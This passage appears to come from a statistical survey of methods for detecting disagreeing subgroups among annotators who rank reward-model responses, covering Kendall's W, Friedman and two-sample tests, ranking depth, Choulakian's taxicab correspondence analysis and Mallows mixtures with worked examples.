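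### Kendall's W and the Friedman test

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how much the items' average positions differ. If annotators ranked $n$ items at random, every average position would be close to $(n+1)/2$. Writing $\bar R_i$ for the average position of item $i$,

$$W = \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\bar R_i - \frac{n+1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

W is 1 when all annotators give the same order and 0 when all items have the same average position. An item's average position is $n$ minus its Borda score, so two pools with the same Borda scores always have the same W. In both example pools, A, B and C have average positions of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, which gives

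$$W = \tfrac{12}{24}\,(0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.04.$$

The Friedman test statistic is W multiplied by $N(n-1)$, where $N$ is the number of annotators. If everyone ranked at random, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For both pools, it is 120 × 2 × 0.04 = 9.6, with 2 degrees of freedom. Random ranking would produce a value at least this large about 0.8% of the time ($p \approx 0.008$).

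A developer could truthfully report this as significant agreement among annotators, even for the divided pool. NAG, a publisher of numerical software, describes the two hypotheses in its documentation as "no agreement" and "some agreement". The divided pool has some agreement because 72 people outnumber 48. A single consensus is a much stronger claim, and it is not one of the two hypotheses.

Dekle, Leung and Zhu (2008), in *Testing intergroup concordance in ranking experiments with two groups of judges*, give a formula that shows what W averages away:

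$$W = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar r + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the Spearman correlation between two annotators' rankings, averaged over all pairs of annotators. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average is about 0.03 in both pools, but in the divided pool every pair's correlation is either 1 or −1.

For two exactly opposed camps with shares $s$ and $1-s$, W equals $(2s-1)^2$. A 90–10 split gives W = 0.64, which looks like a solid consensus with some noise. A 50–50 split gives W = 0, which looks like random ranking even if every annotator is certain. A larger sample makes the test more misleading, because the Friedman statistic grows with $N$. With 1,200 annotators in the same 60–40 camps, the statistic would be 96, which would be overwhelming evidence for "some agreement".

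Ecologists use W to find species that occur together, and they treat a significant result as the start of a search for groups. Legendre's *Species Associations* uses the species as judges. If the overall test rejects independence, the researcher looks for groups of correlated species and then tests how much each species contributes to the agreement within its group.

### Counts of positions and of whole rankings

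The two example pools differ in how often each response takes each position, so a test has to use those counts or the counts of whole rankings. *An Application of Extended Analysis for Ranked Data with Ties* (Brockhoff, Best and Rayner, 2004) describes the same problem in market research, using a comparison of three types of french fries. The Friedman analysis found no differences, but an extended analysis found significant nonlinear effects. A product that some tasters love and others hate can have such an effect, because it gets many first and last places while its average rank stays in the middle.

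A test on positions compares $O_{ij}$, the number of annotators who put item $i$ in position $j$, with the $N/n$ expected from random ranking:

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-N/n)^2}{N/n}.$$

This statistic has $(n-1)^2$ degrees of freedom, or 4 for three items. It is 249.6 for the divided pool and 19.2 for the noisy pool. The Friedman statistic accounts for 9.6 of each total. The remainder, 240 for the divided pool and 9.6 for the noisy pool, reflects how often each response comes second. Random ranking would put B second 40 times on average, but B comes second 120 times in the divided pool and 56 times in the noisy pool.

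The remainder is also significant for the noisy pool, again with $p \approx 0.008$. This is expected, because B would often come second in any pool whose members roughly agree on the order A, B, C. To test for a single consensus, we have to compare the counts with those that one consensus plus noise would produce, rather than with those from random ranking. This requires a model of the noise.

The Mallows model, a natural choice, fits both pools identically. Its best fit to each is centred on A, B, C, and otherwise depends only on the average number of reversed pairs per annotator, which is 1.2 in both. In the fitted model, each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by about 0.72.

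| Order | Expected from one Mallows population | Divided pool | Noisy pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31.3 | 72 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 22.5 | 0 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 22.5 | 0 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 16.1 | 0 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 16.1 | 0 | 16 |
| C, B, A | 11.6 | 48 | 16 |

Summing (observed − expected)²/expected over the six orders gives 245 for the divided pool and 7.8 for the noisy pool, on 4 degrees of freedom. The divided pool's value is too large to be explained by chance. The noisy pool's value has a p-value of about 0.10, so that pool is compatible with a single Mallows population.

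That result would change with more data. If 1,200 annotators gave rankings in the same proportions as the noisy pool, the statistic would be 78 and the test would decisively reject the Mallows model, even though a single population that makes every error equally often would fit those rankings perfectly. A significant misfit therefore rules out only the assumed form of noise. Likelihood-ratio tests check for subgroups more directly by comparing a one-component fit with a two-component fit.

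Counting whole rankings becomes impractical as the number of responses grows, because six responses have 720 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Most orders would never appear in the data, and the chi-squared approximation would fail. Counting how often each response takes each position requires only 81 counts for nine responses. A statistician can also replace the approximation by simulating many pools from the fitted model and checking how often their statistics exceed the observed one.

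### Two groups known in advance

Testing is easier when the possible subgroups are known, as with annotators from two countries. If both groups come from the same population, their rankings should have the same distribution, so we can compare the groups directly without modeling the noise.

In 1976 Maurice Kendall asked how to test whether two groups of judges agree. In an existing test, by Schucany and Frawley, a high average Spearman correlation between members of one group and members of the other counted as evidence of agreement. Hollander and Sethuraman (1977), in *Testing for Agreement Between Two Groups of Judges*, showed that this test can give the wrong answer. They used a survey in which 14 white and 13 black retired women ranked three kinds of company for their leisure time.

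| Preferred company | Average position, white women | Average position, black women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| Women | 1.43 | 2.46 |
| Both | 1.64 | 1.23 |

The groups disagree about all-female company, which came first on average among the white women and last among the black women. But both liked mixed company and neither was keen on all-male company, so the older test still indicates strong agreement (a normal score of 2.83). W has the same problem, since pooling all 27 women gives a Friedman statistic of 19.2 and a p-value below 0.0001, which indicates highly significant agreement despite the difference between the groups.

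Hollander and Sethuraman's own test asks whether the average positions differ between the groups. Let $s$ and $t$ be the two groups' average positions, leaving out one item because positions always add up to the same total. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the positions in the combined sample, and $m$ and $n$ the group sizes. The statistic is

$$B = \frac{mn}{m+n}\,(s-t)^\top C^{-1}(s-t),$$

which was 13.8 for the survey. They obtained the p-value with a permutation test. If the groups do not differ, the group labels are arbitrary, so any other way of dividing the 27 rankings into 14 and 13 was equally likely. There are 20,058,300 ways to do this, and only 4,178 of them gave a $B$ of at least 13.8, so $p = 0.0002$.

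A permutation test does not require assumptions about the distribution of the noise. In reward-model data, one annotator may supply hundreds of rankings, which are not independent, so the test should shuffle annotators between groups and keep each person's rankings together.

Dekle and colleagues compared six such statistics in simulations with 10 or 20 judges per group. Hollander and Sethuraman's was among the three best. The average correlation between groups did poorly because it doesn't account for how strongly the judges within each group agree.

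Incomplete rankings made $B$ less likely to detect differences between groups. In one setting with ten judges per group and ten items, it detected a moderate difference 65% of the time. When the judges left the items they valued least unranked, and those items counted as tied for last, the rate fell to 23%, because shared ties at the bottom make the groups look more alike. Annotators who carefully rank a few good responses and tie the rest would have the same effect.

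The test is also limited to detecting differences in average position. Hollander and Sethuraman accepted this limitation to avoid counting whole rankings. If the divided pool came from one country and the noisy pool from another, $B$ would be exactly zero.

### Testing for differences in pairwise preferences

Reward-model data often consists of pairs, and Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, designed a test for them. Suppose each group compares every pair of $d$ items $k$ times. Item $i$ beats item $j$ in $X_{ij}$ of the first group's comparisons and $Y_{ij}$ of the second's. The statistic is then

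$$T = \sum_{i<j}\left[\frac{X_{ij}(X_{ij}-1)+Y_{ij}(Y_{ij}-1)}{2(k-1)} - \frac{X_{ij}Y_{ij}}{k}\right].$$

If the two groups' true win probabilities for a pair are $p$ and $q$, the pair's term averages $k(p-q)^2/2$. This is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so differences in opposite directions on different pairs cannot cancel out.

The basic version of the test declares a difference if $T$ is at least $11d$. This threshold works better for proofs than for small samples. If 120 annotators in each of two countries ranked three responses, and every pair split 60–40 in one country and 40–60 in the other, $T$ would average 7.2, far below the threshold of 33. Yet comparing 72 wins with 48 on a single pair alone gives $p = 0.002$. Rastogi and colleagues therefore also provide a permutation version, which they use on real data.

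They prove that the test works when

$$k > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon^2 \ge \frac{c}{kd},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between the groups' win probabilities and $c$ is a constant. To detect a difference half as large, each pair needs four times as many comparisons. With more items, each pair needs fewer, because small differences add up across pairs.

The condition $k > 1$ matters most for reward models. If each group judges each pair only once, no test can work without further assumptions. Suppose everyone in both groups chooses at random. Now suppose instead that each group is unanimous on every pair, but the item it favours varies from pair to pair as if by coin flip, independently of the other group. With one answer per pair from each group, both cases look like a series of coin flips, so a test cannot distinguish them. Much reward-model data, including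 most of InstructGPT's, has only one answer per pair.

A model can make up for missing repetition by linking the pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, for example, one score governs all of a response's comparisons, so single comparisons of many pairs still carry information about it. Rastogi and colleagues examined how much such assumptions help once there are repeated comparisons:

- Under weak stochastic transitivity, there is an order in which the higher item wins each pair at least half the time. This does not improve the requirement beyond a constant factor, and neither does a somewhat stricter version called moderate stochastic transitivity.
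- Under strong stochastic transitivity, the higher item also does at least as well as the lower one against every rival. Here, and under Bradley–Terry, a better test might exist, because the proven lower limit on $\epsilon^2$ is only of order $1/(kd^{3/2})$.

In simulations with 20 items, the general test detected differences equally often whether the data followed Bradley–Terry, strong transitivity or neither. A developer who doubts the Bradley–Terry model therefore seems to lose little by using this test, provided each pair has several labels.

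They used it to test whether ratings converted into comparisons match direct comparisons, a question that affects how developers build reward-model datasets. The data came from six experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 workers in each. The tasks included judging people's ages from photos, the relevance of search results and the quality of advertising taglines. Workers were randomly assigned to rate items or to compare them. The 2,017 direct comparisons differed significantly from the 1,671 derived from ratings ($p = 0.003$).

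Because the assignment was random, the difference should come from the question format, not the people. A pool that combines converted ratings with direct choices could therefore look like two populations even if all its annotators had the same tastes. The p-value may be somewhat too small, though, because the permutation test shuffled individual comparisons and each worker supplied about six on average.

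In a second application, the test found no significant change in the relative strength of European football teams between two seasons ($p = 0.971$). This is weak evidence that their strengths stayed the same, because each pair of teams played at most twice a season and the test could easily have missed moderate changes.

For full rankings, Rastogi and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, compute $T$, and then shuffle whole rankings between the groups. Shuffling whole rankings keeps the false-alarm rate correct even though pairs from the same ranking are related, but splitting them into pairs still loses information. When the example pools are treated as two countries, $T = -0.7$, which is no sign of a difference, while a chi-squared comparison of their six ranking counts gives 89 on 5 degrees of freedom.

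### A test based on ranking depth

Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, describe a test that can use this lost information without counting every order. It relies on ranking depth, a measure of how central a ranking $\sigma$ is in a population $P$:

$$D_P(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} d(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) - \mathbb{E}_{\Sigma\sim P}\big[d(\Sigma,\sigma)\big].$$

The first term is the largest possible distance between two rankings, and the second is the average distance from $\sigma$ to a ranking drawn from $P$. The ranking A, B, C is at Kendall distance 0 from 60% of the rankings in the divided pool and 3 from the other 40%, so its depth is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. The depth of C, B, A is 1.2. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test compares two samples by sorting all their depths together and checking whether one sample's depths tend to be higher.

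Depth alone does not distinguish the divided example pool from the noisy one. With the Kendall distance, a ranking's depth depends only on the pairwise splits, which are the same in both pools, so its depth is the same too. In the divided pool, 72 annotators have a depth of 1.8 and 48 have a depth of 1.2, while the noisy pool has intermediate values. The average depth is 1.56 in each pool, and the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.45.

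Local depth, which is the depth of a ranking within its own part of the pool, solves this. The COAST algorithm forms the parts by dividing the rankings according to whether one item is above another, choosing the pair of items that leaves the least disagreement within the two parts. It then divides each part again, and so on. The first split of the divided pool separates the two camps, so every annotator agrees with the rest of their part and has the maximum depth of 3. In the noisy pool, the best first split leaves every annotator with a lower depth, between 2.0 and 2.6.

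Clémençon and Irurozki tried the test on four simulated mixtures of Mallows models over six items, varying the number of components and how tightly the rankings in each component cluster (the scale parameter).

| Mixture | Components | Scale parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

Each test compared the first mixture with one of the others, using a reference sample of 100 rankings. The p-values, averaged over 200 repetitions, were close to zero by the second or third round of splitting when the mixtures differed in scale or number of components.

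This is a promising result for a method that assumes no model, but the evidence is limited. The paper reports that the test consistently found the samples different in the first round, so its result depends on when the splitting stops. Averages of p-values also do not show how often the test would raise a false alarm. Since all four populations were mixtures, the experiment did not test whether the method can tell a mixture from a single population. To use it for this purpose, a developer would need a comparison sample known to come from one population, such as rankings simulated from a fitted Mallows model.

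### Subgroups that follow no recorded trait

Tests that compare known groups can miss a deep division if it is unrelated to the recorded traits. People's taste for long or short answers, for example, might have little to do with their age, gender or nationality. Suppose the divided pool's annotators come equally from two countries, and each country has 36 people who rank A, B, C and 24 who rank C, B, A. The two countries have the same mix of rankings, so even a test on whole rankings would find no difference between them.

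A weak link between trait and taste is almost as hard to detect. If 39 of 60 annotators in one country and 33 of 60 in the other belonged to the larger camp, the difference would have a p-value of 0.26. Detecting a true gap of 65% against 55% with 80% probability takes roughly 370 annotators per country. Even then, the result would look like a modest national difference, with the same majority order in both countries, and would not show that each country contains two opposed camps.

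Developers can test more traits, but each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If 20 traits are unrelated to each other and to preferences, and each test uses the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Testing combinations of traits, such as young women from one country, quickly increases the number of tests.

The Holm correction limits this risk. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The software described on RDocumentation's *kendall.global* page tests W in several groups by permutation, using the Holm correction and 999 shuffles by default. The smallest p-value that 999 shuffles can produce is 0.001, so with more than 50 tests no result could pass the Holm correction, however large the difference. A developer who tests many traits therefore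 needs more shuffles.

If annotators are grouped by their rankings, a fair test for a difference between the groups would form them from one set of prompts and compare the same people's rankings on another. Using the same rankings for both steps would find a difference in almost any pool. For example, dividing the noisy pool into people who prefer A to C and people who prefer C to A guarantees that the two halves disagree, even if all 120 annotators were equally unreliable and would answer differently tomorrow.

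## The Borda count as a criterion for a single consensus

A criterion based on the Borda count doesn't need a recorded trait, as a test between groups does, or a model of the noise, as a goodness-of-fit test does. Under the conditions described earlier, a reward model trained on pooled pairs learns the Borda order, so it matters whether all the annotators lean the same way as that order or some lean against it. *Taxicab Correspondence Analysis of Ratings and Rankings* (Choulakian, 2014) proposed a way to check this, and *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (Choulakian, 2016) turned the check into a procedure for dividing a pool into groups.

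Both papers use taxicab correspondence analysis (TCA). Classical correspondence analysis summarises a table by a few axes along which its rows and columns differ most. It squares the differences, which gives unusual rows and columns a lot of weight, while TCA uses absolute values. Choulakian and Abou Samra (2020), in *Mean absolute deviations about the mean*, compared the two on a table of 22 countries and the trade and treaty organisations they belong to. NAFTA, which had few members in the table, accounted for 82% of the second axis in the classical analysis and 10% in TCA. In TCA, no single row or column can account for more than half of an axis.

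### Finding the first axis

The method starts with a table of Borda scores that has one row for each annotator. An annotator who ranks A first, B second and C third has the row 2, 1, 0.

The analyst then adds one row, called "nega", to represent the opposite of the pool's combined opinion. It holds the sum of everyone's reverse scores, in which an item earns a point for each item ranked above it. The Borda totals for A, B and C are 144, 120 and 96 in both example pools, so the nega row is 96, 120, 144.

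The first TCA axis comes from a search over sets of annotators. Let $r_{ij}$ be the Borda score that annotator $i$ gives item $j$. Subtracting the average score, $(d-1)/2$ for $d$ items, makes the scores of well-ranked items positive and those of badly ranked items negative. TCA chooses the set $I_+$ of annotators that makes this total as large as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big|\sum_{i\in I_+}\Big(r_{ij}-\frac{d-1}{2}\Big)\Big|.$$

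Adding an annotator who broadly agrees with the others increases the total, while adding one with the opposite taste reduces it because positive and negative scores cancel. Multiplying the largest total by $2/(nd(d-1))$, where $n$ is the number of annotators, gives the first dispersion, $\delta_1$, which measures the strength of the axis.

Computer scientists call this problem finding a cut norm, which is the largest sum you can get by choosing some rows and some columns of a table and adding the cells where they meet. Here the chosen columns are a set of liked responses, and the chosen rows are the annotators who favour them on balance. Adding the nega row makes every row and column of the centred table sum to zero, so the axis divides the table into four blocks whose sums have the same absolute value. $\delta_1$ is therefore four times the cut norm of the centred table after its scores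 are divided by $nd(d-1)$.

Three responses can be divided into liked and disliked in only six ways, so we can find the best cut for the example pools by hand. If one response is liked, the sum is the number of annotators who rank it first. If two are liked, the sum is the number who rank the disliked one last.

| Liked responses | Sum in the divided pool | Sum in the noisy pool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 56 |
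| A and B | 72 | 56 |
| B | 0 | 32 |
| A and C | 0 | 32 |
| C | 48 | 32 |
| B and C | 48 | 32 |

In the divided pool, both of the best cuts select the 72 annotators who answered A, B, C, and the other 48 are on the side of the nega row. The noisy pool also has two equally good cuts, but each selects different annotators. The 32 who rank A last are on the nega side if only A is liked, and the 32 who rank C first are on that side if A and B are liked.

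Nine responses have 510 possible cuts, which a computer can easily check. For large tables, Choulakian's algorithm alternately improves the choice of voters and the choice of items until the total stops growing. It can stop before reaching the largest total, so he restarts it from every row. The R package *TaxicabCA* (Allard and Choulakian, 2019) performs the calculation.

### What happens when a pool passes or fails

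The nega row contains the reverse of every ranking in the pool. Choulakian argues that the axis should separate the rankings from their reversals, so a voter on the same side as the nega row contradicts it. He calls the pool globally homogeneous if no voter is on that side. Voters who score exactly zero are not counted as being on that side.

When a pool passes, the position of item $j$ on the first axis is

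$$g_j = \frac{2\beta_j}{d-1} - 1,$$

where $\beta_j$ is its average Borda score. The axis therefore reproduces the Borda order exactly. The nega row accounts for half of the first dispersion and has no effect on later axes, which show only finer disagreements and noise.

In one dataset that meets this criterion, 12 people ranked 20 potatoes whose true order was known. All 12 were on the same side, but their Borda order still reversed three neighbouring pairs, so annotators can share a consensus that is partly wrong.

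When a pool fails the criterion, the analyst removes the voters on the nega side and repeats the analysis until nobody is on that side. The remaining voters form one group. The analyst then applies the same steps to the removed voters to find further groups. Choulakian treats a small remainder as outliers and a larger one as another group, but gives no threshold. He counts 7.65% of the respondents to one survey as a group, while in a later paper he and Allard label 8.6% of the voters in an election as outliers.

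In the 2014 paper, removing one judge changed the result of a tasting. Five judges rated ten duck-liver products, and Choulakian converted the ratings to rankings. One judge tended to rank the products contrary to the others, and without him one product fell from third place to fifth. Choulakian calls the Borda count of the remaining judges a "modified Borda count" and describes voters like him as rogue. That word may suit a tasting panel with strategic voters, but an annotator who opposes the majority may simply have different preferences. Removing such annotators and training on the rest would hide the disagreement the check was meant to find.

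### The global homogeneity coefficient

A pool that passes can still contain more or less disagreement. To measure it, Choulakian compares the first dispersion with $U(d)$, its value when everybody gives the same ranking:

$$U(d) = \frac{m}{2m-1} \quad\text{for } d = 2m \text{ or } d = 2m-1.$$

For three or four items, $U(d)$ is 2/3, and for eight it is 4/7. The global homogeneity coefficient is

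$$\text{GHC} = 100\,\frac{\delta_1}{U(d)}\ \%.$$

The paper illustrates the Borda count with three voters and eight items. The first two voters give the same ranking. The last column below shows each sum minus 10.5, three times the average score of 3.5.

| Item | Voters 1 and 2, each | Voter 3 | Sum for all three | Centred sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 21 | 10.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 17 | 6.5 |
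| C | 5 | 6 | 16 | 5.5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 11 | 0.5 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 10 | −0.5 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 5 | −5.5 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 2 | −8.5 |
| H | 0 | 2 | 2 | −8.5 |

The absolute values in the last column add up to 46. The first dispersion is then 2 × 46/(3 × 8 × 7) = 0.5476. Dividing by $U(8)$ = 0.5714 gives a GHC of 95.8%.

The 95.8% can also be calculated more simply. The absolute values of one voter's centred scores add up to 16, so three voters would reach 48 if nothing cancelled. The actual total is 46, and 46/48 is 95.8%. All of the loss comes from voter 3 placing E above D, which moves D into the bottom half and E into the top half. Voter 3 also orders B and C differently from the others, as well as F, G and H, but these differences don't lower the total because each item stays in its half.

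The coefficient therefore measures whether people agree on which half of the ranking each item belongs in. In another of the paper's examples, two voters put the same four items on top but in opposite orders, and the GHC is 100%. With eight items, a pool could contain 4! × 4! = 576 different rankings and still have a GHC of 100%.

A developer can therefore conclude less from a pass. Suppose half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. The pool passes with a GHC of 100%, although the two halves disagree about which response is best. Choulakian calls such differences local heterogeneity and looks for them on the later axes. But if homogeneous means that everyone shares one consensus ranking, this pool is a mixture.

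The coefficient is even more lenient when the number of items is odd, because centring makes the middle score zero. If everyone ranks A last, and half rank B first while the other half rank C first, the GHC is 100%. According to Choulakian's theorem, a GHC of 100% with an odd number of items requires everyone to put the same item in the middle, but this group is a counterexample.

### Coherent groups and the crossing index

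Choulakian and Allard (2020) developed the method for large samples in *Uncovering and displaying the coherent groups of rank data*. They compare a ranking to a riffle shuffle, in which a deck is cut into two piles that are then interleaved. The two piles represent the items a voter likes and dislikes. A voter with clear-cut preferences ranks every liked item above every disliked one, while other voters rank some disliked items above liked ones.

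If the first axis divides the items into $d_1$ disliked and $d_2$ liked ones, voter $i$ has the position

$$f_i = \frac{2d_1}{d} - \frac{4}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j\,\text{disliked}} r_{ij}.$$

The voter's position depends only on the total Borda points that the voter gives to the disliked items. With ten items, four of them disliked, this total is at least 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and each extra point moves the voter one step towards the nega side. There are at most $d_1d_2+1$ positions, here 25, running from 48/90 to −48/90.

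The crossing index measures how much the two piles mix:

$$\text{Cross} = 1 - \frac{\delta_1}{2d_1d_2/(d(d-1))}.$$

The crossing index is zero if every voter ranks all the liked items above all the disliked ones. When the two groups are the same size, the index equals 100% minus the GHC, which is 4.2% in the three-voter example. This relation does not hold when the groups differ in size. In one of Choulakian's examples, all voters put A first out of four items and disagree about the rest. The crossing index is zero, but the GHC is only 75% because the axis separates one item from the other three.

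Voters at the same position form a cluster. Choulakian and Allard call the cluster coherent if its members have a positive position and keep it when the analyst runs TCA on them alone. A coherent group is the union of the coherent clusters found in one round. The analyst removes this group, looks for the next one among the remaining voters, and finally places the smallest groups in a "noisy group" of outliers.

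The second condition makes this procedure stricter than the 2016 procedure. In a survey of sushi preferences, for example, 335 of 5,000 people had a positive position but did not form a coherent cluster, so they stayed in the pool for later rounds.

### The two example pools

In the divided pool, both procedures correctly separate the 72 annotators who answered A, B, C from the 48 who answered C, B, A. Each group has a GHC of 100% and a crossing index of zero.

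They also divide the noisy pool. Suppose the analyst uses the axis on which only A is liked. The 2016 procedure then removes the 32 annotators who rank A last. The other 88 pass on the same axis, with a GHC of 63.6%. The 32 also pass, with a GHC of 100%, because they all rank A last and split evenly between B and C. The group with the highest score may therefore have nothing in common except a random error.

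The 2020 procedure divides the annotators further. Those who rank A second have a position of zero, which is not positive, so the first coherent group contains only the 56 who rank A first. Several axes tie for the remaining 64, and one of them leads to a group of 32 who rank B first and another of 32 who rank C first.

| Procedure | Groups in the divided pool | Groups in the noisy pool |
|---|---|---|
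| Choulakian | 72 and 48 (GHC 100% each) | 88 (GHC 63.6%) and 32 (GHC 100%) |
| Choulakian and Allard | 72 and 48 (crossing index 0 each) | 56, 32 and 32 (crossing index 0 each) |

If the noisy pool consists of 120 equally unreliable people, these groups reflect only chance differences in their answers. The 63.6% may indicate that the largest group is less united than either camp in the divided pool, but the verdict is the same for both pools, and the crossing index shows no sign of this difference.

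### Noise alone can make a pool fail

The criterion has no noise model and gives no p-value. With three responses, a pool whose consensus is A, B, C can pass only if nobody ranks A last or nobody ranks C first. Under any noise model that gives every order some probability, as Mallows and Plackett–Luce do, a growing pool will eventually include both kinds of ranking and fail, even if all its annotators come from one population.

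In the Mallows population from the first section, where each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, one annotator in seven ranks A last and the same share ranks C first. The chance that nobody ranks A last is 21% in a sample of ten and about one in 100 million in a sample of 120. Collecting more data therefore makes this population almost certain to fail, even though it has one consensus by construction. With only two responses, any pool that isn't unanimous fails.

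Longer rankings help because one misplaced item has less effect on an annotator's position. In the 2014 paper, for example, Choulakian analysed two simulated tests in which 1,000 students answered 100 questions. The questions correspond to annotators, and all 100 leaned the same way despite the noise in the answers. But each question's direction was based on 1,000 answers, while an annotator who ranks three to nine responses supplies only three to nine scores.

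The same paper gives the chance that random data on $Q$ questions pass as $1/2^{Q-1}$, or 1 in 512 for ten questions, so with enough questions the criterion rarely mistakes guesses for agreement. A developer also needs to know how often the criterion makes the opposite error, splitting a population that has one noisy consensus, but the papers do not report that rate.

Simulating pools from a fitted model could supply the missing comparison. In the single Mallows population fitted to both example pools in the previous section, about 28 of 120 annotators would rank A last. Roughly one such pool in five would have 32 or more, as the noisy pool does, but fewer than one in 10,000 would have the 48 found in the divided pool. With this comparison, the number of people on the nega side can distinguish the two pools, but the criterion now depends on the Mallows model's assumptions about noise.

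### The case for the method

An analyst who fits a mixture model usually has to choose the number of components or compare fits with different numbers. Choulakian's procedure continues until no voters are left to divide, without the analyst setting the number of groups in advance. The final number still depends on which small groups the analyst counts as outliers and, as in the noisy pool, on how the analyst breaks ties.

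The method also shows exactly which annotators do not fit, which could help a developer find those who misread the instructions or reversed the scale. Choulakian and Allard regard this as one of its two main advantages. The other is that a table of the scores crossing between liked and disliked items shows the kinds of disagreement within a group. A mixture model would give only a central ranking and a measure of spread.

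Their most interesting argument is that a distance-based mixture model may absorb a small group into a large one, because the distance between two rankings has a maximum and the small group can never be very far from the large one. In a German survey of political goals, Choulakian found a group of 7.65% of respondents that two earlier mixture models had missed and that matched a theory about the respondents' values.

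Agreement with an outside theory is some evidence that the group is real, but the evidence is weaker because the method also produces small, tidy groups from noise. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) points out that we seldom know whether the voters in a real election were polarised, so a failure to find clusters may reflect either the voters or a poor method. For the same reason, any clusters found may also reflect either the voters or the method.

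Simulated groups avoid this problem. Clémençon and Irurozki tested their COAST algorithm on rankings of 20 items from four Mallows components with different noise levels, and it recovered the components almost perfectly. Choulakian's 2016 and 2020 papers rely on surveys and small constructed examples, so they do not show how often the method recovers real groups or finds false ones.

Another weakness of the method for reward-model data is its handling of incomplete rankings. It can give unranked items the average of the remaining scores, but when Choulakian kept only each person's top two choices in the political survey, the analysis found two groups instead of three.

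For now, the criterion is more useful for suggesting groups of annotators than for confirming them. Confirming them requires a second set of prompts, as it does for any groups formed from the annotators' own rankings.

Independent evaluations are hard to find. Choulakian has continued to work on TCA, and *Quantification of intrinsic quality of a principal dimension in correspondence analysis* (2021) cites the 2016 paper. Research on riffle shuffles has continued with probability models. The model in *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (2026) draws a random order for each of two sets of items, independently, and uses a third random draw to interleave them. It divides the items, whereas Choulakian and Allard's procedure divides the voters. The model also assigns a probability to every ranking, so a statistician can test whether the data depart from its predictions by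 more than chance would produce.

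## Fitted models: mixtures of Mallows and Plackett–Luce rankings

The Borda criterion has no noise model, so it cannot distinguish a small group of annotators with different preferences from careless answers. A mixture model might make this distinction possible because it assigns a probability to every ranking. An analyst fits a model with one group to the pooled rankings, then a model with two, and tests whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.

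### Fitting a Mallows mixture

Let $\phi = e^{-\alpha/n}$ be the factor by which each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability in a Mallows model with the Kendall distance. At $\phi = 0$ everybody gives the central ranking, and at $\phi = 1$ all orders are equally likely. For $N$ rankings $r_j$ and $G$ components, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sum_{g=1}^{G}\omega_g\,\frac{\phi_g^{\,d(r_j,\rho_g)}}{Z(\phi_g)},$$

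where component $g$ has share $\omega_g$, central ranking $\rho_g$ and noise level $\phi_g$. Fitting the model means finding the values that make $\ell$ as large as possible.

This would be easy if the analyst knew who belonged to which group. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around the problem by alternating between guessing the memberships and refitting the groups:

1. Choose starting values for the shares, centres and noise levels.
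2. In the E-step, compute the probability that each annotator belongs to each component, given the current values:

$$z_{jg} = \frac{\omega_g P_g(r_j)}{\sum_{h}\omega_h P_h(r_j)}.$$

3. In the M-step, refit each component, counting annotator $j$ with weight $z_{jg}$. The new share is the average weight. The new centre is the order with the smallest weighted total distance to the rankings. The new $\phi_g$ is the value at which the model's average distance from the centre equals the weighted average in the data.
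4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

For the divided pool, suppose the two components start with centres A, B, C and C, B, A, equal shares, and a noise level of $\phi = 0.5$ each. An annotator who answered A, B, C has no reversed pairs relative to the first centre and three relative to the second, so the first component is eight times as likely to have produced that answer. The annotator therefore belongs to it with probability 8/9, or 89%. The M-step then raises the first component's share to 58% and lowers the noise levels to 0.12 and 0.24. The next E-step assigns every annotator to the correct group with a probability above 99%. The shares settle at 60% and 40%, and both noise levels shrink towards zero.

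EM can fail if its starting values are poor. If both components begin with the same centre and noise level, every annotator gets the same membership probabilities, so the components stay identical and EM never separates the groups. In *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues (2014) simulated five million rankings of ten items from two Mallows groups and counted how often EM, started from random centres, recovered both central rankings exactly. It never did so in 20 runs when the centres ordered four or fewer of the 45 item pairs differently, and it succeeded in 60–80% of runs when they ordered 30 or more differently. Some of these failures reflect their implementation, which often did not converge, but they show why analysts run EM from many starting points and keep the best result.

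### Why Spearman distance leads to the Borda order

Finding the best centre in the M-step can be easy or very hard, depending on the distance. The Spearman distance adds up squared differences in position. Since every ranking contains the same positions 1 to $n$, expanding the square gives

$$d(r,\rho) = \sum_i (r_i-\rho_i)^2 = 2\Big(c_n - \sum_i r_i\rho_i\Big), \qquad c_n = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}.$$

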